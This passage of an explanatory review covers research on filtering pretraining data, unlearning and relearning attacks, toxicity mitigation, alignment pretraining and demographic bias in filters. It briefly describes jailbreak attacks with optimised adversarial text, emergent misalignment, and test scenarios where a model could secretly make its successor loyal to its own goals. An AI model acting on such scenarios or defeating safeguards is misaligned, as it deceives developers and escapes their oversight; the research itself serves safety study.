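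Using loss as the measure also favours masking and removal, since both act on it directly. Rathi and Radford therefore gave the largest models some instruction training and asked them questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. The difference between methods was clearer on open questions that people commonly search for, such as how adults get botulism. A language model graded the answers and rated those from token-filtered models at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering reduced correctness less. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

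Token filtering slightly lowered scores on multiple-choice questions about biology, which is close to medicine, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million weights at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At any given loss on medical text, token filtering led to a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering did.

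In models of up to 521 million weights, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started only after 40% of training. This fits the suspicion that Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro too late to undo what the model had already learned.

### Wrong labels

To see how much labelling mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a share $r$ of decisions changes an error rate of $e$ to $e(1-r) + (1-e)r$, so flipping one decision in ten raises it from 11% to about 19%. The first few added errors did the most harm and later ones did progressively less, so a small drop in accuracy matters most when a developer's classifier is already good.

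A poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer lowers the threshold until it catches nearly all the target text. For example, a filter that removes 99% of medical text and 50% of all other text leaves the model with one hundredth of the medical text but half of everything else. A larger model, trained on a larger corpus, can make up for losing half its general text much more easily than for losing 99% of its medical text. In the experiments, aggressive filters came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low general loss as models grew. At any fixed size, however, they made the model worse at everything, so a developer with a poor classifier needs extra computation and text to compensate.

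Rathi and Radford also trained a token classifier on cruder labels, giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document, and it was only slightly worse. This could help with filtering out weapons research, where experts can judge a whole paper more easily than they can mark each word in it.

### Retraining, and comparison with RMU

Unlearning tries to achieve the same result after pretraining, at far lower cost. A common method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It resembles circuit breaking, but where circuit breaking turns the activations for harmful text away from their old direction, RMU pushes them all towards a single random one. With $h$ and $h'$ again for the activations before and during this training, RMU minimises

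$$\lVert h'(x_{\text{medical}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h'(x_{\text{other}}) - h(x_{\text{other}}) \rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is the random direction, $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects other text. Rathi and Radford applied it for 1,000 steps and changed only three layers of each model.

Fine-tuning reversed the effect of RMU more easily than that of any filter, although RMU had at first seemed to remove more. The unlearned 1.8-billion-weight model had about three times the medical loss of the model with token removal, but most of that loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning on medical papers. To reach the unfiltered model's loss, models needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal. Filtering's advantage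 over RMU grew with model size. Presumably the unlearned model still had most of its medical knowledge in the layers that RMU did not change, and fine-tuning only had to restore access to it.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model trained on data with the medical content filtered out may still answer medical questions badly, so a developer would want it to decline them. Filtering might make such refusals harder to teach, since a subject seems harder to recognise when it is missing from the training data. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse health questions with a single sentence and to answer ordinary requests normally, then trying new questions of both kinds.

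The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model had trouble telling the two apart and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. It did better when the models signalled refusal with a single special token instead of a sentence, but it still did worse than the others on health questions.

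Rathi and Radford attribute the result to medical words being nearly new to the model after token removal. To refuse correctly, the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it has not. Recognising abuse is harder because abusive text consists largely of words that also appear in harmless text. This may be why earlier studies found that filtering toxic text made models worse at spotting it. The researchers also tested whether small models' activations could be used to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Token-filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered one, as expected if all medical text were equally unfamiliar to them.

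A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology. And if refusal does depend on unfamiliar words, fine-tuning the model on medical text to restore its knowledge would probably also weaken its refusals.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the unwanted documents that a filter would discard to teach the model what it should not learn. They worked with the same corpus and the same target, medicine, and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights.

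Their method starts with an ordinary document filter, which removes the most medical documents until 20% of the corpus is gone. Pretraining then runs on the rest. After every 50 steps, the program takes one step on the most medical of the removed documents and moves the weights in the opposite direction from usual, so that the model becomes worse at predicting them. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

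$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{kept}}(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ its gradient (the direction in which it rises fastest), $\eta$ the step size, and $c$ the strength of the suppression, between 3 and 5 in the main experiments. Researchers had mostly used this second step, gradient ascent, on finished models, where it tends to damage general ability. During pretraining, the 50 ordinary steps that follow can repair much of the damage.

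Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on them. These are the results for the models with 1.03 billion weights. Losses are shown as differences from the unfiltered model's loss, and the medical and biology columns show the loss on correct answers to exam-style questions.

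| Method | General text | Medical questions | Biology questions | Retraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

DETER needed over 20 times as many retraining tokens as document filtering alone, up from three times at 113 million weights. It also harmed biology less than token removal or RMU did. The table supports token filtering less than Rathi and Radford's own results do. Token removal and document filtering both raised the loss on biology questions by about a third as much as the loss on medical ones, so removing single tokens did not spare biology here. However, Glarou and Jaggi measured answers to questions instead of loss on research papers, and did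 not adjust the two filters to affect medicine equally.

The protection is slight in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens, and every model that Glarou and Jaggi attacked returned to the unfiltered level. When they continued the attack on their two largest models, DETER lost its advantage over token removal on medical questions but still outperformed document filtering. They pretrained each model only once and leave open whether combining suppression with token filtering would work better than either alone.

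### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Gradient routing lets the model learn from the unwanted text but stores what it learns in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it with a three-step procedure. They add spare neurons to some layers, train the model so that unwanted text mainly changes those neurons, and delete them at the end, with a little further training to repair the damage. In its simplest form, an example with gradient $g$ changes the weights by

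$$\theta_{\text{removable}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{removable}} - \eta\, g_{\text{removable}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{rest}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{rest}} - \eta\, m\, g_{\text{rest}},$$

with $m = 0$ for text labelled as unwanted and $m = 1$ for everything else.

Routing has an advantage over simply deleting the labelled text when the labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a model of 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from those about forests and trees. When they left some of these stories unlabelled, routing removed more than filtering did, but it made the model somewhat worse at predicting the other stories. They call the cause of the greater removal absorption. Training on the labelled stories creates features for forests in the removable part of the network, and these features also help to predict the unlabelled stories. That leaves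 less error for the rest of the network to correct, so it learns less about forests.

In a larger test, with 0.7 billion weights, they routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". At first, deleting the removable part hurt the model's performance on general text as much as on hazardous biology. After a short repair and some retraining on hazardous biology, the loss on that subject was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. The gap remained when they left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so routing had affected the model's performance on the subject beyond those words.

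Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and measured how much unwanted knowledge still leaks into the rest of the model. They reserved one attention head and a few dozen neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject. On some text that was clearly about other subjects, they switched the reserved part off so that the model learned to work without it. In one test, they trained models on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leak was therefore equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text, whereas a filter would have let all of that text through. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

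They trained their largest model, with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. It ended up with less knowledge of biology than a model trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science, but with more knowledge of the other three subjects. The method made training about 5% less efficient. Restoring the knowledge of biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as it did for the strictly filtered model, compared with 50 steps for RMU.

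Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens, far more than the 0.1 to 2 million in Glarou and Jaggi's attacks on larger models. Part of the difference probably comes from the target the attacker had to reach. Shilov and colleagues tested on the same kind of Wikipedia article that their unfiltered model had trained on. Glarou and Jaggi tested on journal articles, but their unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so the attacked models could catch up with it partly by learning how journal articles are written. Token counts from different studies are therefore weak evidence of which defence is stronger.

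The largest version so far comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. General text updates the shared network, while virology text always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the shared network. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off. With four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a single training run yields 16 combinations, so a hospital could get a model with virology but not cybersecurity. Filtering would require a separate pretraining run for each combination.

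At 800 million weights, Roland and colleagues tested six of the 16 combinations: all four modules off, each on by itself, and all four on. They also tested one combination, with only virology on, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The results were close to those of filtering at every size. When half of the text had no labels, the 800-million-weight model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model given 60% of the training, compared with 85% for filtering. These figures correspond to compute slowdowns of about 1.7-fold and 1.2-fold, far below Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold. The sensitive text made up 1% of the corpus, so even the ordinary model had learned little about these subjects beyond what general text could teach it. Roland and colleagues have not tested how well the separation holds up after post-training, which could weaken it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026),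 in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have adapted routing to post-training to isolate unwanted behaviour in models of up to 32 billion weights.

### Distilling an unlearned model

All the methods above except RMU require a developer to plan ahead. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining unlearning with distillation for a model that already exists. In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. Many developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models.

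Lee and colleagues first showed why unlearning alone fails. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on both English and Korean text were almost identical to those of the English-only model. It still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two models trained to match those outputs had behaved alike before learning Korean, so the difference in speed must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

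Their method follows from this. The developer applies RMU or another unlearning method to the model, then trains a student with random weights to imitate it on ordinary unlabelled text. The student learns what the teacher still displays and never receives what the teacher only hides. Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting afresh:

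$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). Distillation then repairs the student. More damage made the unwanted knowledge harder to recover but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the student resisted retraining about as well as a model pretrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

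These results come from models of about 100 million weights that were made to unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division. The largest test targeted knowledge of hazardous biology and hacking in Gemma 2 2B. Distillation again slowed relearning, but the student scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and some rival methods offered a similar balance of safety and ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled the student on too little text, only 0.015% as much as Gemma's original pretraining used. A developer with the original corpus could distil for longer, but the compute required would be closer to that of pretraining again.

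## Filtering toxic text

Developers filtered abuse out of training data years before they filtered out weapons knowledge. Google trained its T5 language model on web pages from 2019, after deleting every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Researchers call text toxic if it is profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening. They expected that removing it from the training data would make models produce less of it.

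Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this on models with 1.5 billion weights. They scored the documents in C4, a corpus of web pages, with the Perspective API, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. They then pretrained a separate model for each of several toxicity thresholds. They measured how toxic the models' continuations of prompts were and how well the models recognised toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples, an ability content moderation depends on. They also tested question answering on unrelated subjects. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

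| Documents removed | Corpus left | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but it removed 39% of the corpus and made the models worse at recognising toxicity. The loss was larger than average on the hardest test, a set of adversarial examples of hate speech, where the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Training on less text may explain some of the decline, but it cannot explain all of it, because removing the least toxic 8% of documents improved both recognition and question answering.

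Other filters can counteract a toxicity filter. When Longpre and colleagues kept only pages that resembled Wikipedia and books, toxic output rose by 7% to 11%, perhaps because books contain a lot of profanity and sex. They advised preserving a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and curbing its toxic output afterwards.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took this advice further and added toxic text. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a cleaned version of C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of clean text constant, so that no model did worse for lack of it. They trained the model twice on each mixture.

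Their reason for expecting a benefit has to do with how models store concepts. A model seems to represent many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept $i$ by its entanglement,

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 for a direction at right angles to all the others and 1 for a direction that coincides with another. With $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, where $N$ is larger than $M$, the highest entanglement cannot be lower than

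$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)\,M}}.$$

Three concepts in a plane, for example, can at best lie along lines 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5.

Overlap matters for methods that make a model less toxic by changing its activations. If the direction for toxicity has an entanglement of 0.9 with the direction for some harmless subject, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 9 units along the other direction, and the model gets worse at that subject.

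Li and colleagues trained a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions on data in which some features were rare. The rare features were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. If the same is true of toxicity, a model trained on almost no toxic text will not separate toxicity well from other concepts.

Evidence from inside the larger models modestly supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic from harmless text. Each probe used the activations of a single attention head, a part of the model that combines information from different words. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan text were on average about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean model. The difference was clearer among the best heads, which matter most for the next step.

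That step was steering, in which a program shifts the activations of the 30 heads with the most accurate probes away from the toxicity direction as the model generates text. Li and colleagues compared steering with a written instruction to be respectful, ordinary fine-tuning, and DPO, the preference method described earlier. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), and scored the results from 0 to 100 with the Perspective API. The last two columns show the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

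| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
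| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. DPO gives the most convincing result, because it hardly changed the clean model, while the 4chan model ended up less than half as toxic on RTP at almost the same loss. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 4chan model's advantage was under three points on both collections.

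The steering results are weaker than they look, since the same setting damaged the 4chan model more. At a loss of 3.23, a model assigns the correct next token only a little over half the probability it would at 2.60. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, which had similar losses. They did about equally well on RTP (14.3 and 13.3), but the 4chan model kept a large advantage on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8).

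Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 harmful requests, each with added text that a program had optimised to defeat the model's safeguards. The attack worked on 46% of requests to the clean model and 38.5% to the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

Steered models became more toxic again when the 4chan share rose above 10%, but even at 25% they were less toxic than the clean model. Ordinary web text is much less toxic than any of these mixtures. In the version of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, only about 2% of documents scored above 0.95 for toxicity. The experiment therefore shows that a corpus with almost no toxic text can be a bad starting point for post-training, but it does not settle whether developers should stop filtering ordinary web text.

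### Rewriting, refusals and harm tags

A developer can also teach a model about harmful subjects without showing it the original text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a corpus of this kind for models with 1.7 billion weights. Two classifiers rated each document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher rating counted. The researchers then treated the documents according to their scores:

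- They kept documents with a score of 0 as they were.
- A language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to add context. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, for instance, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- Documents with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why.
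- The language model also turned these dialogues into essays on the ethics of the request, which the researchers call moral education.

Every model then received the same post-training, including refusal training, and afterwards refused nearly every harmful request. To test whether the refusals would last, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals even though the problems are harmless. They then counted how many harmful requests each model complied with.

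| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Harm tags added | about 8% | about −12 |

Filtering by itself made the model more compliant, by five points. Maini and colleagues suggest a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. However, the rise is small for a comparison of individual training runs, and keeping only the safest documents also narrowed the range of subjects in the training data. The later reductions in compliance are larger and harder to attribute to chance. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the "largest gain", but in their figures it brought the smallest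 of the four reductions. They added the materials in only one order, so each one's contribution might differ in another order.

The last row depends on a special token, the harm tag, that a program inserted at random positions in passages the classifiers had marked as unsafe. Safe passages never contained it, so the model learned to predict the tag around harmful text. During generation, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and picks the most fluent of the rest. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, compliance after the mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times as high.

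These additions did not noticeably lower scores on general tests. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the model refused no more often than the ordinary one, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in false refusals.

### Conditional training

The harm tag extends a method from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. In conditional training, a classifier scores every sentence in the corpus, and a program puts a marker in front of it, "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" otherwise. For a document with sentences $x^1, \dots, x^n$ and markers $c^1, \dots, c^n$, pretraining maximises

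$$\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n).$$

The model trains on all the text and learns what kind of text follows each marker. A developer who wants harmless output puts the "good" marker at the start of the prompt.

Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training on models with 124 million weights, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. They measured toxicity as the average probability a classifier gave that a sample of the model's writing was toxic. This was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011, about one-thirteenth as high, after conditional training. The conditionally trained model did about as well as the ordinary one on general language tests. It also stayed much less toxic than the ordinary one when another model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would produce toxic text, although its toxicity was still rising at the end.

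The markers worked better when added earlier in training. Models that received them only for the last half or tenth of training did not perform as well as the model that had them from the start. This agrees with Maini and colleagues' result for tags added during fine-tuning.

Filtering also came first or second in reducing unwanted text on each of the three tasks in this comparison, which covered toxic text, personal information and badly formatted code. On the last two, it reduced the models' general abilities more than any rival method did. The design of conditional training leaves the model able to produce abuse, and anyone who can begin a prompt with the "bad" marker can elicit it. The method would therefore be a poor sole defence for an open-weight model.

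### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to change how a model tends to behave by adding good examples to its training data. Web text about AI includes many stories and warnings about machines that deceive people or seize power, and a model told to act as an AI assistant might imitate these machines. To test this, they trained models with 6.9 billion weights and varied only the text about AI.

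Tice and colleagues measured misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers and users want, with 4,174 short scenarios that each offered two options. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The unfiltered model picked the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing the 9.3% of pretraining data flagged by a word list, which included most discussion of AI and stories of hostile machines, lowered the figure to 31%. Keeping all that text and adding invented documents in which AI systems face such choices and behave well, equal to about 1% of the training tokens, lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about AI systems that misbehave raised it from 45% to 51%.

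The unfiltered model's score of 45% is close to the 50% that random choice would give, so it may have had little preference either way. This makes it less clear that the web had taught the model to misbehave. The added documents also closely resembled the test, with thousands written for each of 2,671 scenarios. On the other 1,503 scenarios, which had no matching documents, the good examples still lowered misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples had no effect.

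The benefit lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Even the model pretrained with bad examples did better than the unfiltered one after the same post-training, much as the models exposed to 4chan had become easier to improve. Developers may be able to use the method without pretraining again, since adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout.

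The good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. They did not prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. A model's choice between two written options is weak evidence of how it would act over a long task with real tools.

This method does not require a developer to find every harmful document, which no filter can guarantee. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) and *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that data that looks safe can still make a model misaligned.

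### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering seems to have worked much better against dangerous biological knowledge than against toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because precise knowledge comes from few documents, while a model can pick up a tendency such as toxicity from almost any kind of text. They also suggest, following Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues, that a model may have to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

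To test the explanation, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' post-trained models, one pretrained on ordinary data and one on filtered data. They fine-tuned each model on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. When they put examples of compliance in the prompt instead, the filtered model complied considerably more often. Circuit breaking, the post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, worked well on both.

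Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, provide indirect evidence that harmful tendencies draw on patterns found throughout the pretraining corpus. They studied models that learn to behave badly in general when fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Inside these models, a direction for general misalignment had more influence on how the model handled pretraining text than a direction for the narrow kind.

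A model does not always need to understand harm to resist it. Rathi and Radford's model refused health questions more reliably when it had learned almost nothing about medicine. Understanding may be necessary only for harmful behaviour whose wording resembles harmless text, such as abuse.

Other results show that filtering can weaken a model's tendencies as well as limit its knowledge. Longpre and colleagues halved toxic output by filtering, Korbak and colleagues found it hard to improve on filtering, and Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices by a third just by removing text about AI. The first two studies tested models before any alignment training, so their results do not show how well the improvement would survive an attack.

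The effect of filtering may depend more on how concentrated the relevant text is than on whether the target is knowledge or a tendency. Text about AI, like text about dangerous biology, uses a distinctive vocabulary and makes up a small part of the web, and filtering out discussion of AI had a clear effect. Filtering had a weak effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill, which would fit this explanation if much of that skill comes from ordinary programming text.

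O'Brien and colleagues' explanation would be wrong if filtering could make a tendency as hard to restore as knowledge of biology. A developer could test this by pretraining one model with abusive text and one without, giving both the same refusal training, and counting how many steps of fine-tuning each withstands. The models would have to be larger than those in the toxicity experiments, which had 0.1 to 1.7 billion weights. The biology models had 6.9 billion, so size could partly explain the difference between the two sets of results.

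## Whose text and images the filters remove

Filters mistakenly delete more harmless material by or about some groups of people than others. Some groups appear more often near the words or images that a filter targets, and some write in dialects that a classifier mislabels as abuse. A filter meant only to remove pornography or insults can therefore leave a model with less training data about these groups.

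### The word list behind C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what filtering had removed from C4, the web corpus used to train Google's T5 model. Google had discarded very short pages, pages that did not seem to be in English, and every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene words as people typed. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, so the filter would have removed a court ruling on sex discrimination as well as pornography.

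Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the list to see what it had removed. The list had deleted about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but these held 21% of the tokens. They were on average more than three times as long as the remaining pages, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by subject. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Filtering was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of deleted pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including some that discussed same-sex marriage.

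The word list also removed pages in some dialects much more often than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, using the tweets' locations and US census data. The list deleted 42% of the pages labelled as African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. It deleted 32% of the pages labelled as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. Pages labelled as African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus.

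But these labels are often wrong. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to read pages from C4 that the same model had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the model gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% figure therefore covers both real dialect and other text, and the true removal rate for African American English could be higher or lower.

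Newer filters show a similar pattern. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages that the dialect model had labelled with at least 80% confidence. Thirteen gave African American English lower average scores than White-aligned English, which makes those pages more likely to be deleted. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as an example of good writing. This comparison depends on the same unreliable labels.

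Removing such text can also help the people it portrays. In C4, filtering with the word list lowered the share of supposed African American English that the native speakers considered stereotyping or inappropriate for a model to write. They still considered about a quarter of the remaining text stereotyping, although they agreed little on which texts were. They thought 51% of the remaining texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect.

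### Flag rates by gender and region

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares how often seven systems flag sentences about different groups. Four are filters for pretraining data. Two of these are lists, the one used for C4, often called the Shutterstock list, and Hatebase, a list of slurs. The other two are classifiers, one used to build the open corpus Dolma and the other, HateBERT, trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The remaining three systems are guardrails, models that check requests and responses once a language model is in use.

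The researchers searched 102,727 English documents from a web snapshot for words that name gender identities and nationalities. They also looked up the gender and birthplace of every person named. The table shows the percentage of sentences about each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
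| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 6.5 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 26.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 37.9 | 98.7 |

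The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people, women more often than men, and Central Americans more often than Western Europeans. Guardrails may therefore also flag topics that the word list keeps out of the training data. The other three filters did not show this pattern. Hatebase flagged transgender people slightly less often, because its slurs mostly target other groups.

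The percentages look so high because the researchers calculated them only within a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, not from everything written about a group. This choice can even make a filter appear to treat two groups differently when it doesn't. Suppose a word list flags 20 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a second filter flags 20 other sentences about the first group but only 5 about the second. The word list then accounts for 20 of the 40 flagged sentences about the first group (50%) and 20 of the 25 about the second (80%), although it flagged 2% of all the sentences about each group.

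The published figures also do not quite fit this description. If each sentence in the set had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. The researchers may have used a different threshold or set of sentences in part of the analysis.

An earlier study by Stranisci and Hardmeier measured removals as a share of all mentions of named people and found far lower rates. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. The Dolma classifier removed under 1% of the mentions of every group, but it removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men (0.9% against 0.3%). The gender difference therefore remains when the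 rates are calculated on this better base. The study did not cover transgender people, and its results do not support the claim of a general bias against people from outside the West.

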